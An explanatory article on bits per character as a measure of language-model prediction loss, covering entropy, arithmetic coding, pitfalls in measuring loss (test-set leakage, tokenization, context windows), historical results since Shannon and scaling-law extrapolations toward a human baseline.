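# Prediction loss in bits per character as a measure of language-model progress, and the human baseline

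## What bits per character measures

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train such models, including the ones behind today's chatbots, by adjusting them to give more probability to what comes next in real text. Bits per character measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its characters, so lower is better. The score predates these models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people predict the next letter of a text, so researchers can at least ask how a program's score compares with a human one.

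### A worked sum

Suppose a predictor, either a person or a program, has seen the words "The cat slept on the" and a space, and the next word is "chair". Before each character, the predictor assigns a probability to every character that might come next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The loss for the character that does come next is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. The calculation below uses invented but plausible probabilities.

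| Next character | Probability it had | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| h | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| a | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| i | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The total is 6.15 bits over five characters, or 1.23 bits per character. Most of the bits come from the start of the word, where it could still be "bed" or "sofa". Shannon saw the same pattern in a human subject, who guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly and made most errors at the beginnings of words and syllables.

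The loss uses a logarithm so that losses add when probabilities multiply. The five probabilities multiply to 0.014, about one in 71, and minus log2 of that is again 6.15. Halving a probability adds one bit to the loss. A character given a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits, and one given a probability of zero would add infinitely many, so a usable model gives every character a probability above zero.

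Over a long text the average of these costs is the cross-entropy loss. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, write it per character as

bits per character = −(1/T) × Σ log2 p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the next piece of text, the upright bar means "given", and T is the number of characters. The pieces are usually tokens, chunks such as a short word or part of a longer one. They averaged four to five characters in the models that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested. A model with long tokens makes fewer and harder predictions than a model with short ones, and dividing by T puts the two on the same footing.

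Training software generally uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats; one nat is about 1.443 bits. A published loss may therefore need converting from nats to bits as well as from tokens to characters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token, which is 3.69 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, the paper's assumed range, this is 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character. At 4.79 characters per token, which Scheibner and colleagues counted for one of their models on web text, it would be 0.77. The number of characters per token must be measured with the same tokenizer and on the same text as the loss.

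Many papers instead report perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict. It equals 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. In the "chair" example, the perplexity is 2.3 per character. A perplexity is hard to interpret without its unit, because the loss of 2.56 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 13 per token but only about 2 per character.

### Why the loss is also a file size

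If a sender and a receiver both have the same predictor, the sender can transmit a text in about as many binary digits as its total prediction loss in bits. Shannon explained the principle with identical twins. One twin guesses a passage letter by letter, writing a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. The other twin, who would make the same guesses, can restore the passage from that record.

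Arithmetic coding compresses text using the probability of every possible next character, and it wastes almost no bits. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next characters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the character that comes next, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The compressed file is a short binary fraction that identifies the final interval.

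Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, encode the string AIXI as an example. The letter A has probability 0.45 and narrows the interval from 0–1 to 0–0.45. The I narrows it to 0.09–0.36, and the last letter leaves 0.322–0.341. The width of this final interval, 0.019, is the probability of the whole string, which corresponds to an ideal code length of −log2(0.019), or 5.7 bits. The actual code, 0101010, has seven bits, compared with 32 for storing the four letters at eight bits each. The overhead beyond the ideal length is at most two bits for the whole text, so it is negligible when averaged over the characters of a book.

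Lowering a model's loss is therefore the same as shortening the files it would produce as a compressor. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) recounts how Schmidhuber and Heil combined a neural network's next-character probabilities with a coder of this kind in the 1990s.

The count leaves out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, but the total came to 1,408.9 per cent with the parameters included. Huang and colleagues omit the parameters because their size becomes negligible when one model compresses enough text. That seems the right choice for a measure of prediction, although a model that had stored the test text in its parameters would score close to zero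 bits per character.

### The part no predictor can remove

Even a perfect predictor has some loss. Suppose the writers in an archive spell a word "gray" three times in four and "grey" otherwise, and nothing earlier in the text shows which is coming. At the third letter, the best a predictor can do is give "a" a probability of 0.75 and "e" 0.25. The loss is then 0.415 bits when the letter is "a" and 2 bits when it is "e", or 0.811 bits on average. This average is the source entropy of the choice, the loss of a predictor whose probabilities match the true frequencies. Any other probabilities give a higher average loss.

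| Probability given to "a" | Average loss (bits) | Excess over source entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 0.90 | 0.944 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 1.672 | 0.861 |

The predictors at 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99 would all guess "a" first and be right equally often. Their losses differ because the loss also depends on how confident each one was, and being confident but wrong adds a lot to it.

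In every row the loss is the source entropy plus an excess. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log2(p/q), where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the predictor's. For the even bet it is 0.75 × log2(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log2(0.25/0.5) = 0.189. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every outcome. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) present it as the extra bits needed to transmit Kylo Ren's words with a code built for Darth Vader's.

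For running text, the definition must account for context. Shannon considered the uncertainty of the next letter given the preceding letters, and defined the entropy of the language as the limit of that uncertainty as the number of preceding letters grows without bound. With 27 symbols (the alphabet and the space), the uncertainty is 4.76 bits if all are equally likely. It drops to 4.03 with letter frequencies, to 3.32 with one preceding letter and to about 3.1 with two. With around 100 letters of context, he estimated roughly one bit. He added that the figures become less certain with longer contexts and depend more on the type of text.

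That warning still holds. The true frequencies in the gray/grey case were stipulated, but nobody knows them for real prose, and a measurement gives only the total loss, which is an upper bound on the source entropy. Scheibner and colleagues found that the average loss per character of web text was still falling slowly with nearly 10,000 characters of context. Loss on poetry was higher and did seem to reach a plateau. The definition also treats language as a random process with fixed statistics, which it plainly is not. Source entropy is therefore a clear concept, but English has no fixed value of it that one could look up and subtract from the total loss.

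### The text, the people and the models

Source entropy is a property of the text. Human prediction loss measures, in bits per character, how badly people on average predict text that somebody else wrote and that they have not seen before. Model loss is the same measure for a program. On the same text, with the same context, neither people nor models can average below the source entropy. The theory does not determine which of them comes closer to it.

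The three are easy to confuse, partly because Shannon used a person's guesses to estimate the entropy of English. Given 100 letters of context, his subject guessed the next letter correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 cases. From the tally of guesses, Shannon derived bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These are bounds on the source entropy, not a range of human scores. Shannon distinguished the ideal predictor from the human one. He had proved the lower bound only for ideal prediction, and he used rough calculations to argue that it also held for his data.

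People have excess loss on human writing, even though people produce it, because predicting a text is a different task from producing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), gives the example of someone making up nonsense words and ending with "mongo". The speaker needs no skill to say it, but a listener would need an astonishing knowledge of the speaker to give it even a 20 per cent chance beforehand. News reports describe events that no reader foresaw, and an author may have spent days on a paragraph that the predictor must anticipate in real time.

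Yudkowsky also concludes that models like GPT-4 are trained on a task harder than being a human. A commenter agrees that the task has no ceiling at human intelligence but disputes his argument for this. They argue that foreseeing random slips would be like predicting lottery numbers, so such examples are weak evidence of what a real model will learn. The objection seems sound, because an invented word or a chance slip mostly adds to the source entropy, which raises the loss for people and programs alike.

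Another of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two large primes, then the smaller prime, then the larger. The product determines both primes, so their source entropy is zero. Yet a predictor unable to factor a 200-digit number would have a loss of over 300 bits on a 100-digit factor. Excess loss is the part that better prediction could remove in principle, though some of it may be beyond any predictor that anyone could build.

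### Two claims about GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) took GPT-3's abilities as support for the view that intelligence comes from simple networks and learning rules applied at sufficient scale. The argument relies heavily on two claims about loss. Branwen wrote that people "can achieve closer to 0.7 bits per character" on the models' own task, which meant a model was still more than 0.4 bits worse than people. The 0.7 figure has a complicated origin. He also held that "the last bits are deepest" because a model learns spelling and common phrases early, so avoiding the remaining errors requires knowledge and reasoning.

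Together, the two claims imply that the gap in loss between a model and a human measures the model's distance from human ability. A human score of 0.7 bits per character is informative about ability only if loss is linked to ability, and the claim that the last bits require deep understanding doesn't indicate how many bits are left unless there is a human score to compare against. Researchers could already extrapolate loss as computing power grew, so the claims also seemed to offer a way to predict when models would reach human ability.

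Branwen tried the calculation in a footnote and called it irresponsible. He guessed from a few word-prediction benchmarks that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person. He put GPT-3's loss at 1.73 per token and halved it to get a human value of 0.86, rather than starting from the 0.7. He then used a fitted formula in which loss equals 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the computing power used for training. Reaching 0.86 would take 2.2 million times the computing power of GPT-3. The fastest trend of the day would have reached that level in 2027, but he expected the trend to break.

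The essay mixes units when it describes GPT-3 as halving GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, while the formula behind the 1.73 gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the fall is about a quarter. The human value, which Branwen guessed, matters far more. Because the exponent in the formula is so small, raising the target from 0.86 to 1.0 cuts the required computing power from 2.2 million times GPT-3's to about 95,000 times, a factor of 23.

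## How to measure a model's loss in bits per character

To measure a model's loss, you need a text, its length in characters, and access to the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a text that people wrote after the model's training data ended.
2. Split it into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
3. Run the model through the text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.
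4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of each probability and add up the results.
5. Divide the total by the number of characters in the text, not by the number of tokens.

The arithmetic is simple, but several of these steps involve a choice that changes the result, so published figures for the same model differ a good deal.

### Choosing the text

A model's loss depends heavily on the genre of the text. Huang and colleagues measured the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at 0.527 bits per character on web pages, 0.429 on mathematics papers and 0.287 on Python code. Code is probably easier to predict because much of it is indentation, keywords and names that have already appeared. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* reports lower losses on children's stories than on other fiction, and the highest losses on modern poetry.

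Which of two models scores better can depend on the text, so a figure in bits per character means little without the name of the text. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B did worse than Llama 2 70B on the web pages (0.559 against 0.527) but better on the mathematics papers (0.394 against 0.429) and the code (0.274 against 0.287).

Cleaning the text also matters because raw web pages are full of menus and cookie notices. These are nearly identical from page to page and take few bits to encode, so leaving them in lowers the average. Huang and colleagues filtered their web pages and converted the mathematics papers from LaTeX, a typesetting language, into a simpler format.

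Small samples give noisy results. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA 7B on ten batches of 100,000 tokens from one test file. The loss ranged from 0.675 to 0.748 bits per character across batches, with a standard deviation of 0.023. Huang and colleagues drew three samples of 131 million characters each, and the standard deviation for a given model was only about 0.002. If two models are tested on different small batches, a difference of 0.01 between them could easily be chance. The difference is more informative if both are tested on the same text.

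### Leaked test text

New text is necessary because memorisation lowers a model's loss without making it better at predicting anything else.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, measured the effect by compressing monthly versions of the same 500 Wikipedia articles from 2017 to 2023. They report compressed size as a percentage of the original. A raw byte is eight bits, so multiplying the percentage by 0.08 gives bits per byte. Meta trained LLaMA mostly on web pages from 2017 to 2020. The 65-billion-parameter model scored 0.286 bits per byte on the 2017–2022 versions of the articles and 0.374 on the 2023 versions, 31 per cent worse. The seven-billion-parameter model went from 0.594 to 0.620, about 4 per cent worse. The ordinary compression program gzip did slightly better on the 2023 versions, so the articles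 themselves had not become harder.

Even the 2023 figure probably makes the large model look better than it is, because Wikipedia articles keep much of their old wording from one year to the next. The large model's loss was 40 per cent below the small model's on the 2023 articles, but only 6 per cent below on BBC news stories newly written that year. The gap most likely shrank because the large model had memorised much more of Wikipedia than the small one had.

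A text with a recent date may not be new. Valmeekam and colleagues measured LLaMA 7B at 0.709 bits per character on text8, a standard test file made from Wikipedia. They suspected leakage, so they also tried a book that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had released in May 2023, and got 0.842. But the book, *Legends of Texas*, dates from 1924, and parts of it may already have been online elsewhere. Folklore also differs from an encyclopaedia, so the gap of 0.13 bits cannot be attributed to leakage alone. The web pages that Huang and colleagues used have a similar weakness, because they were crawled in September and October 2023 but may have been online for years.

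Developers can avoid exact copies by withholding part of their data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how loss depends on model size, data and computing power, reserved 660 million tokens of web text as a test set and also tested on books, Wikipedia and other collections. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Even developers may be unable to use the standard language-modelling test sets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, omits many of them because they derive from Wikipedia or other sources in the training data.

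Outsiders can instead look for signs that a model trained on a passage. A method called Min-K% Prob examines the tokens in the passage to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, such as the lowest fifth. In an unfamiliar passage, some of these tokens will have very low probabilities. If even the lowest probabilities are fairly high, the model has probably trained on the passage. Huang and colleagues applied the method to benchmark questions and found signs that Alibaba's Qwen models had trained on two sets of mathematics problems, including test questions from one of them.

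A drawback of new text is that some of it is machine-written. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* reports low losses on a set of AI-generated children's stories, though their simple vocabulary may explain this just as well as machine authorship does. Text known to be written by people seems safer for a comparison with human readers.

### Alphabet, characters and bytes

The text8 file contains only Shannon's 27 symbols, and Valmeekam and colleagues stripped their book to the same set. This makes a model's score easier to compare with Shannon's results, but it changes the task. The model no longer has to predict capitals or commas, which removes some of the loss. But it also lacks the cues they gave about names and sentence endings, and it was trained on little text of this kind. Valmeekam and colleagues warn that the restriction may be unfair to the model. Some of these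 effects lower the score and others raise it. No formula converts a 27-symbol score into one for full text, so comparing the two requires running the model on both versions.

Dividing by bytes instead of characters makes only a small difference, at least in English. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a plain letter takes one byte, an accented letter two, and a curly quotation mark or long dash three. If 2 per cent of the characters in a text take three bytes and the rest take one, the text has 1.04 bytes per character, and a loss of 0.60 bits per character is 0.577 bits per byte. That difference can be as large as the gap between two competing models. In Chinese, most characters take three bytes, so confusing the two units would produce an error of almost a factor of three. Li and colleagues label a column "BPB", which normally means bits per byte, but describe it in their text as bits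 per character. The numbers match their compression percentages multiplied by 0.08, so they are bits per byte.

### From tokens to characters

Li and colleagues ran five open models from 2023 on the same Wikipedia text, and the models rank differently per token than per byte. The table gives the results, with bytes per token calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
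|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 2.31 | 3.83 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 2.39 | 3.91 | 0.611 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 65,000 | 2.70 | 4.05 | 0.665 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 126,000 | 2.71 | 4.28 | 0.635 |
| Qwen 7B | 152,000 | 2.75 | 4.43 | 0.622 |

Qwen has the highest loss per token, but its tokens are also the longest. ChatGLM3's loss is lower than Qwen's per token but clearly higher per byte. The larger vocabularies produced the longer tokens.

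A published loss in nats per token converts as follows:

bits per character = nats per token ÷ (0.693 × characters per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and it is not needed if the loss is already in bits per token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama 3.3 70B on 925 stories from Reddit. Assuming three characters per token instead of four makes the converted figure a third higher. Anyone with the text and the tokenizer can count the actual number of characters per token in seconds.

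The loss should be the total number of bits for the whole test set divided by its total number of characters. This gives each character equal weight, whereas averaging the scores of separate documents gives a short note as much weight as a long report.

The tokenizer should also be reversible, meaning that the exact text can be rebuilt from the tokens, as it was in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Some older tokenizers replace rare words with a single "unknown" token. The model then doesn't have to predict how those words are spelled, so the measured loss is too low for the original text. Even with a reversible tokenizer, most strings can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the usual procedure counts only the probability of the standard split. This slightly overstates the loss, but the error is much smaller than the one from unknown tokens.

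### How much context the model gets

In principle, more context cannot make the next token harder to predict, because a perfect predictor could ignore whatever did not help. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds on this with the hypothesis that the remaining uncertainty falls as a power law of context length, so each further token helps less. Real models behave roughly this way over short ranges, as Valmeekam and colleagues found with LLaMA 7B.

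| Tokens of context | Bits per character, text8 | Bits per character, *Legends of Texas* |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.914 | 1.092 |
| 127 | 0.751 | 0.897 |
| 255 | 0.724 | 0.862 |
| 511 | 0.709 | 0.842 |

The longest setting took about 16 times as long to run as the shortest.

When a text is longer than the model's window, the tester also has to decide how to divide it. One way is to split the text into chunks of, say, 2,048 tokens and score each one separately, but the model then predicts the start of every chunk with almost no context. With a sliding window, the tester instead scores only the last 512 tokens in the window, using the 1,536 before them as context, then moves the window forward by 512 tokens and repeats. After the opening of the text, every scored token has at least 1,536 tokens before it. This takes about four times as much computation as scoring separate chunks.

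Li and colleagues tried both methods on the 2023 Wikipedia articles. Their percentages convert to these figures in bits per byte:

| Model | Chunks of 2K | Chunks of 4K | Chunks of 8K | 2K sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.603 | 0.593 | – | 0.583 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.611 | 0.601 | 0.597 | 0.591 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.665 | 0.652 | 0.645 | 0.637 |

The short sliding window gave a lower loss than even the 8K chunks. Llama 2 had a lower loss than Mistral wherever the two had the same setting, but comparing Mistral's sliding-window score (0.591) with Llama 2's score on 2K chunks (0.603) would have made Mistral look better.

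Document length also affects the measurement, because the high-loss opening makes up more of a short document. The Reddit stories ran from about 100 to 2,500 tokens. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* plots each story's total loss against its length and uses the slope of the fitted line, which largely excludes any fixed extra loss at the start. Dividing total loss by total length would include that extra loss, so the two methods can give different results for the same stories.

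### Which model, and whether its size counts

The test usually uses a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant that answers requests. Huang and colleagues exclude such models because they are no longer general predictors of arbitrary text. An assistant's score therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a base model's, even if the two belong to the same model family.

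The tester can compute the loss from the model's probabilities alone, without producing a compressed file. Valmeekam and colleagues did both, and got 0.7093 bits per character from the probabilities and 0.7101 from arithmetic coding. With the same model and text, a simpler coder that used a whole number of bits for each token, rounding up, needed 0.845. Part of a reported compression ratio may therefore be due to the coder's inefficiency.

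Compression contests add the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file, so that an entrant cannot hide the text inside the program. The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, applies this rule to a fixed extract of Wikipedia. Under such a rule a large language model cannot compress a small file well, because the model itself counts toward the total. Even a gigabyte of data was far too little for Llama 2 in the test by Delétang and colleagues, since seven billion parameters at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits.

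On *Legends of Texas*, the standard compressor zlib needed 2.80 bits per character and LLaMA 7B needed 0.84, a saving of 1.96. At that rate, the total saving would equal the model's own size after about 57 billion characters. The text would have to be more than 11 trillion characters long for the model's size to add less than 0.01 bits per character to the score. Leaving the model's size out of the score, as Huang and colleagues do, removes the contest's protection against memorised text, so the tester has to choose the text carefully instead.

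### GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the same unit

Branwen's claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss mixes bits and nats. For GPT-2, he read a perplexity of about 10 off a chart and took its base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.32 bits. For GPT-3, he put its training computation, 3,640 petaflop/s-days, into the scaling formula and got 1.73, which is in nats. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.

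The formula's result is very probably in nats, because 1.73 bits per token would be implausibly low. At four to five characters per token, it would equal 0.35 to 0.43 bits per character, far below the 0.527 that Huang and colleagues measured on web pages for Llama 2 70B, a model from three years later. In contrast, 1.73 nats is 2.50 bits per token, or 0.50 to 0.63 bits per character. The test texts differ, so this comparison supports nats but doesn't prove it.

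If that reading is right, the perplexity nearly halved, from about 10 to 5.7, while the loss per token fell by only a quarter.

The two losses may also come from different text, in which case part of the remaining quarter may not be progress. The Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text, allows a more direct comparison. Branwen lists perplexities on it of 35.7 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3. In bits, these are 5.16 and 4.36, a fall of about 15.5 per cent. If both perplexities use the same word count, the loss per character would fall by the same percentage.

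The correction matters for an argument in the essay. Branwen extended the formula to a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation and got a loss of 1.24. He then asked what a further fall of about 30 per cent might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a fall of 50 per cent. The forecast fall, which is 28 per cent, is unaffected because 1.73 and 1.24 both come from the same formula. But the correction reduces GPT-3's own fall to 25 per cent, so the next fall would have been proportionally slightly larger than GPT-3's, rather than much smaller as in the essay.

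### Checking a published figure

The questions below cover the choices that most often make a comparison between two figures invalid. The answers are for Llama 2 70B on web pages (Huang and colleagues) and LLaMA 7B on text8 (Valmeekam and colleagues).

| Question | Llama 2 70B: 0.527 | LLaMA 7B: 0.709 |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of text is it? | Cleaned web pages | Wikipedia |
| Could the model have trained on it? | Less likely: crawled a year after the training data ended, though some pages may be older | Probably |
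| Which characters does it contain? | Ordinary text | 27 symbols |
| What are the logarithm and the divisor? | Base 2, characters | Base 2, characters |
| How much context did the model have? | Window of 1,900 tokens, sliding by 512 | 511 tokens |
| How large is the sample? | 131 million characters | 4.6 million characters |
| Is it a base model? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model's size count? | No | No |

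The two figures use the same unit but were measured under different conditions, so the difference of 0.18 bits between them is not the advantage of the newer and larger model. Huang and colleagues also ran LLaMA 7B on their own web pages, with the same window, and got 0.629. With the text and window held the same, the difference is 0.10 bits.

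## How far model loss has fallen, and how low it can go

A model's loss on text it has not seen is an upper bound on the source entropy of that kind of text. Better models have been lowering this bound for seventy years, but their losses cannot provide a lower bound, because a later model may do better. Researchers therefore estimate the lowest possible loss by extrapolating to larger models or longer contexts.

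### The record since 1951

Shannon's figures for letter frequencies and short letter strings go as low as about 3.1 bits per character. Counting letter strings cannot go much further because most long strings are too rare to count, so Peter Brown and colleagues used words instead. Their 1992 model, trained on 583 million words, predicted each word from the two before it. On the Brown Corpus, a million words of American prose, it reached 1.75 bits per character with all 96 printable characters included.

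Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996) reports that figure alongside their work on PPM, a program that counts which characters have followed each short string. Their best version looked back at most five characters. They tested it on the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, the biography Shannon took his samples from, after reducing the text to 27 symbols.

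| Version of PPM | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| No training text | 2.40 |
| Trained on the earlier chapters and the biography's five later volumes | 1.60 |
| Common letter pairs such as "th" also treated as single symbols | 1.49 |
| Jefferson's own writings added to the training text | 1.46 |

Neural networks went much lower. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.85 bits per byte on Wikipedia for compressors built on the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The ordinary compressor gzip needs 2.58 on the same data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.667 bits per byte for DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on the web pages in the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The newest figures in the table below, which *Know Your Limits* also cites, are for DeepSeek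 V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| Reported | Predictor | Text | Characters | Loss (bits per character unless marked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Letter frequencies | General English | 27 | 4.03 |
| 1951 | Two preceding letters | General English | 27 | about 3.1 |
| 1992 | Two preceding words | Brown Corpus | 96 | 1.75 |
| 1996 | PPM with training text | Chapter of a biography | 27 | 1.46 |
| By 2023 | paq8h, a compression program | text8 (Wikipedia) | 27 | 1.2 |
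| 2022 | Gopher, 280 billion parameters | The Pile, web pages | Full text | 0.691 per byte |
| 2022 | Chinchilla, 70 billion | The Pile, web pages | Full text | 0.667 per byte |
| 2023 | LLaMA 7B | text8 (Wikipedia) | 27 | 0.709 |
| 2023 | LLaMA 7B | *Legends of Texas* | 27 | 0.842 |
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B | Cleaned web pages | Full text | 0.527 |
| By 2025 | Transformer compressors | Wikipedia | Full text | 0.85 per byte |
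| 2025 | DeepSeek V3 | The Pile, excerpts | Full text | 0.55 per byte |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | The Pile, excerpts | Full text | 0.54 per byte |

The last two models came out in 2024, so the lowest loss today is probably lower.

### Which rows can be compared

Gopher and Chinchilla are the cleanest comparison because they come from the same developer, were trained with the same amount of computation and were tested on the same text. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and its loss on web pages is 3.5 per cent lower. It did better on all 19 parts of the Pile. Its largest improvement over Gopher, 16 per cent, was on old books from Project Gutenberg, where overlap with its training books may have helped.

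The losses of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 can be compared with each other, but not with Chinchilla's 0.667, which covers only web pages. Chinchilla's losses on other parts of the Pile ranged from 0.337 on computer code to 1.111 on mathematics exercises, so an average over the whole Pile depends on how much of each kind of text it includes.

On text8 the loss fell 41 per cent, from 1.2 bits per character for paq8h to 0.709 for LLaMA 7B. Part of that drop may have come from LLaMA memorising Wikipedia text. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran LLaMA on only a section of the 100-megabyte file, but took the paq8h figure from earlier work on the whole file. Conventional compressors such as paq8h start with no knowledge of English and learn from the file as they go, whereas a language model is trained beforehand. Scheibner and colleagues consider an estimate that allows prior learning closer to what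 people usually mean by the entropy of English.

The drop from 1.75 bits per character in 1992 to 1.46 in 1996 is misleading. When Teahan and Cleary ran PPM on the Brown Corpus itself, without training text, they got 1.90 at best, even though they used a 27-symbol alphabet, which improved compression by about 10 per cent in their tests. The 1.46 depended heavily on training with millions of characters by the same biographer, and unrelated training text helped much less.

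With these reservations, loss on 27-symbol English has fallen by about four fifths since the letter-frequency model. Few people expected such a large drop. Teahan and Cleary thought large improvements might be difficult, and they cite an estimate from cryptography that put the limit for 26-letter English at 1.5 bits per character. LLaMA's loss is close to half of that. The 26-letter alphabet leaves out the space, but this explains only a little of the difference. The estimate was extrapolated from counts of letter strings, so it missed any patterns that such counts cannot capture.

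Badger and Neligeorge propose another way to lower the upper limit. They give the predictor a short summary of the whole passage, including the text it has yet to predict, and add the summary's size in bits to the prediction loss. They report better compression than ordinary transformers achieved with similar computation. The total is still an upper limit, because a better summary or a better predictor could reduce it.

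### Loss as a power law of computing power

The best-known extrapolation follows the computation spent on training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, with the computation well divided between model size and training text, the loss followed a scaling law:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

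Here L is the loss in nats per token and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.050 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation.

The exponent varies slightly between fits. The formula that Branwen used for GPT-3 has an exponent of 0.048, which gives a fall of 10.5 per cent for each tenfold increase in computation. Kaplan's group also got 0.057 from runs that all processed the same number of tokens between adjustments to the model, but they recommended 0.050 for predictions because it corrects for the computation that those runs wasted. These small differences matter when predicting large falls in loss. Halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the computation at 0.057 and 1.9 million times at 0.048.

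A power law of this form falls towards zero, where a model would predict every text with certainty. Kaplan's group saw no levelling off in their data but expected it eventually, since language has some entropy. They also found that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. They estimated that efficient training uses only about 1.8 times as much text for every tenfold increase in computation. Their formula for limited data implies that with so little extra text, the loss can fall only as roughly C^−0.03, but the formula above has it falling as C^−0.05. At some point, the formula above must therefore predict a lower loss than the data allow.

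"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its trends for compute and data cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, or 0.57 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token. It suggests that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. The compute estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper describes the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, announced four months later, had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the estimated compute.

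### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann and colleagues built a floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is again in nats per token. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. The middle term is the cost of having a model of limited size, and the last is the cost of limited training.

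For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula adds 0.05 to the minimum loss for limited model size and 0.25 for limited training data, giving a loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it adds 0.08 and 0.16, giving 1.94. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 2.8 per cent lower than Gopher's, close to the measured difference of 3.5 per cent on web pages.

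Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D operations. If developers divide it optimally between model size (N) and training text (D), the loss in excess of 1.69 falls by about 30 per cent for every tenfold increase in computation. With Gopher's computation, the lowest loss possible under the formula is 1.93. The table shows two extrapolations from that point, one using Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 with no floor and the other using the formula above.

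| Computation relative to Gopher's | Without a floor (nats per token) | With a floor of 1.69 (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 1.72 |

The power law predicts almost as low a loss with ten times the computation as the other formula does with a million times. If the floor is real, no amount of computation can bring the loss on this text below 1.69, which matters for attempts to calculate when models would reach a human level of loss.

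Small experiments can hardly distinguish the two curves. Between 10^20 and 10^21 operations, the formula with a floor predicts that loss will fall by 10 per cent, while the pure power law predicts 11 per cent. For a tenfold increase from Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the formula with a floor predicts a fall of less than 4 per cent. The floor's effect becomes visible only when the loss is close to it, which requires models trained with a lot of compute.

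### What the fitted floor contains

Hoffmann and colleagues write that the constant "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". That would follow if the formula were exactly right and the best possible transformer were also the best possible predictor, but neither is certain.

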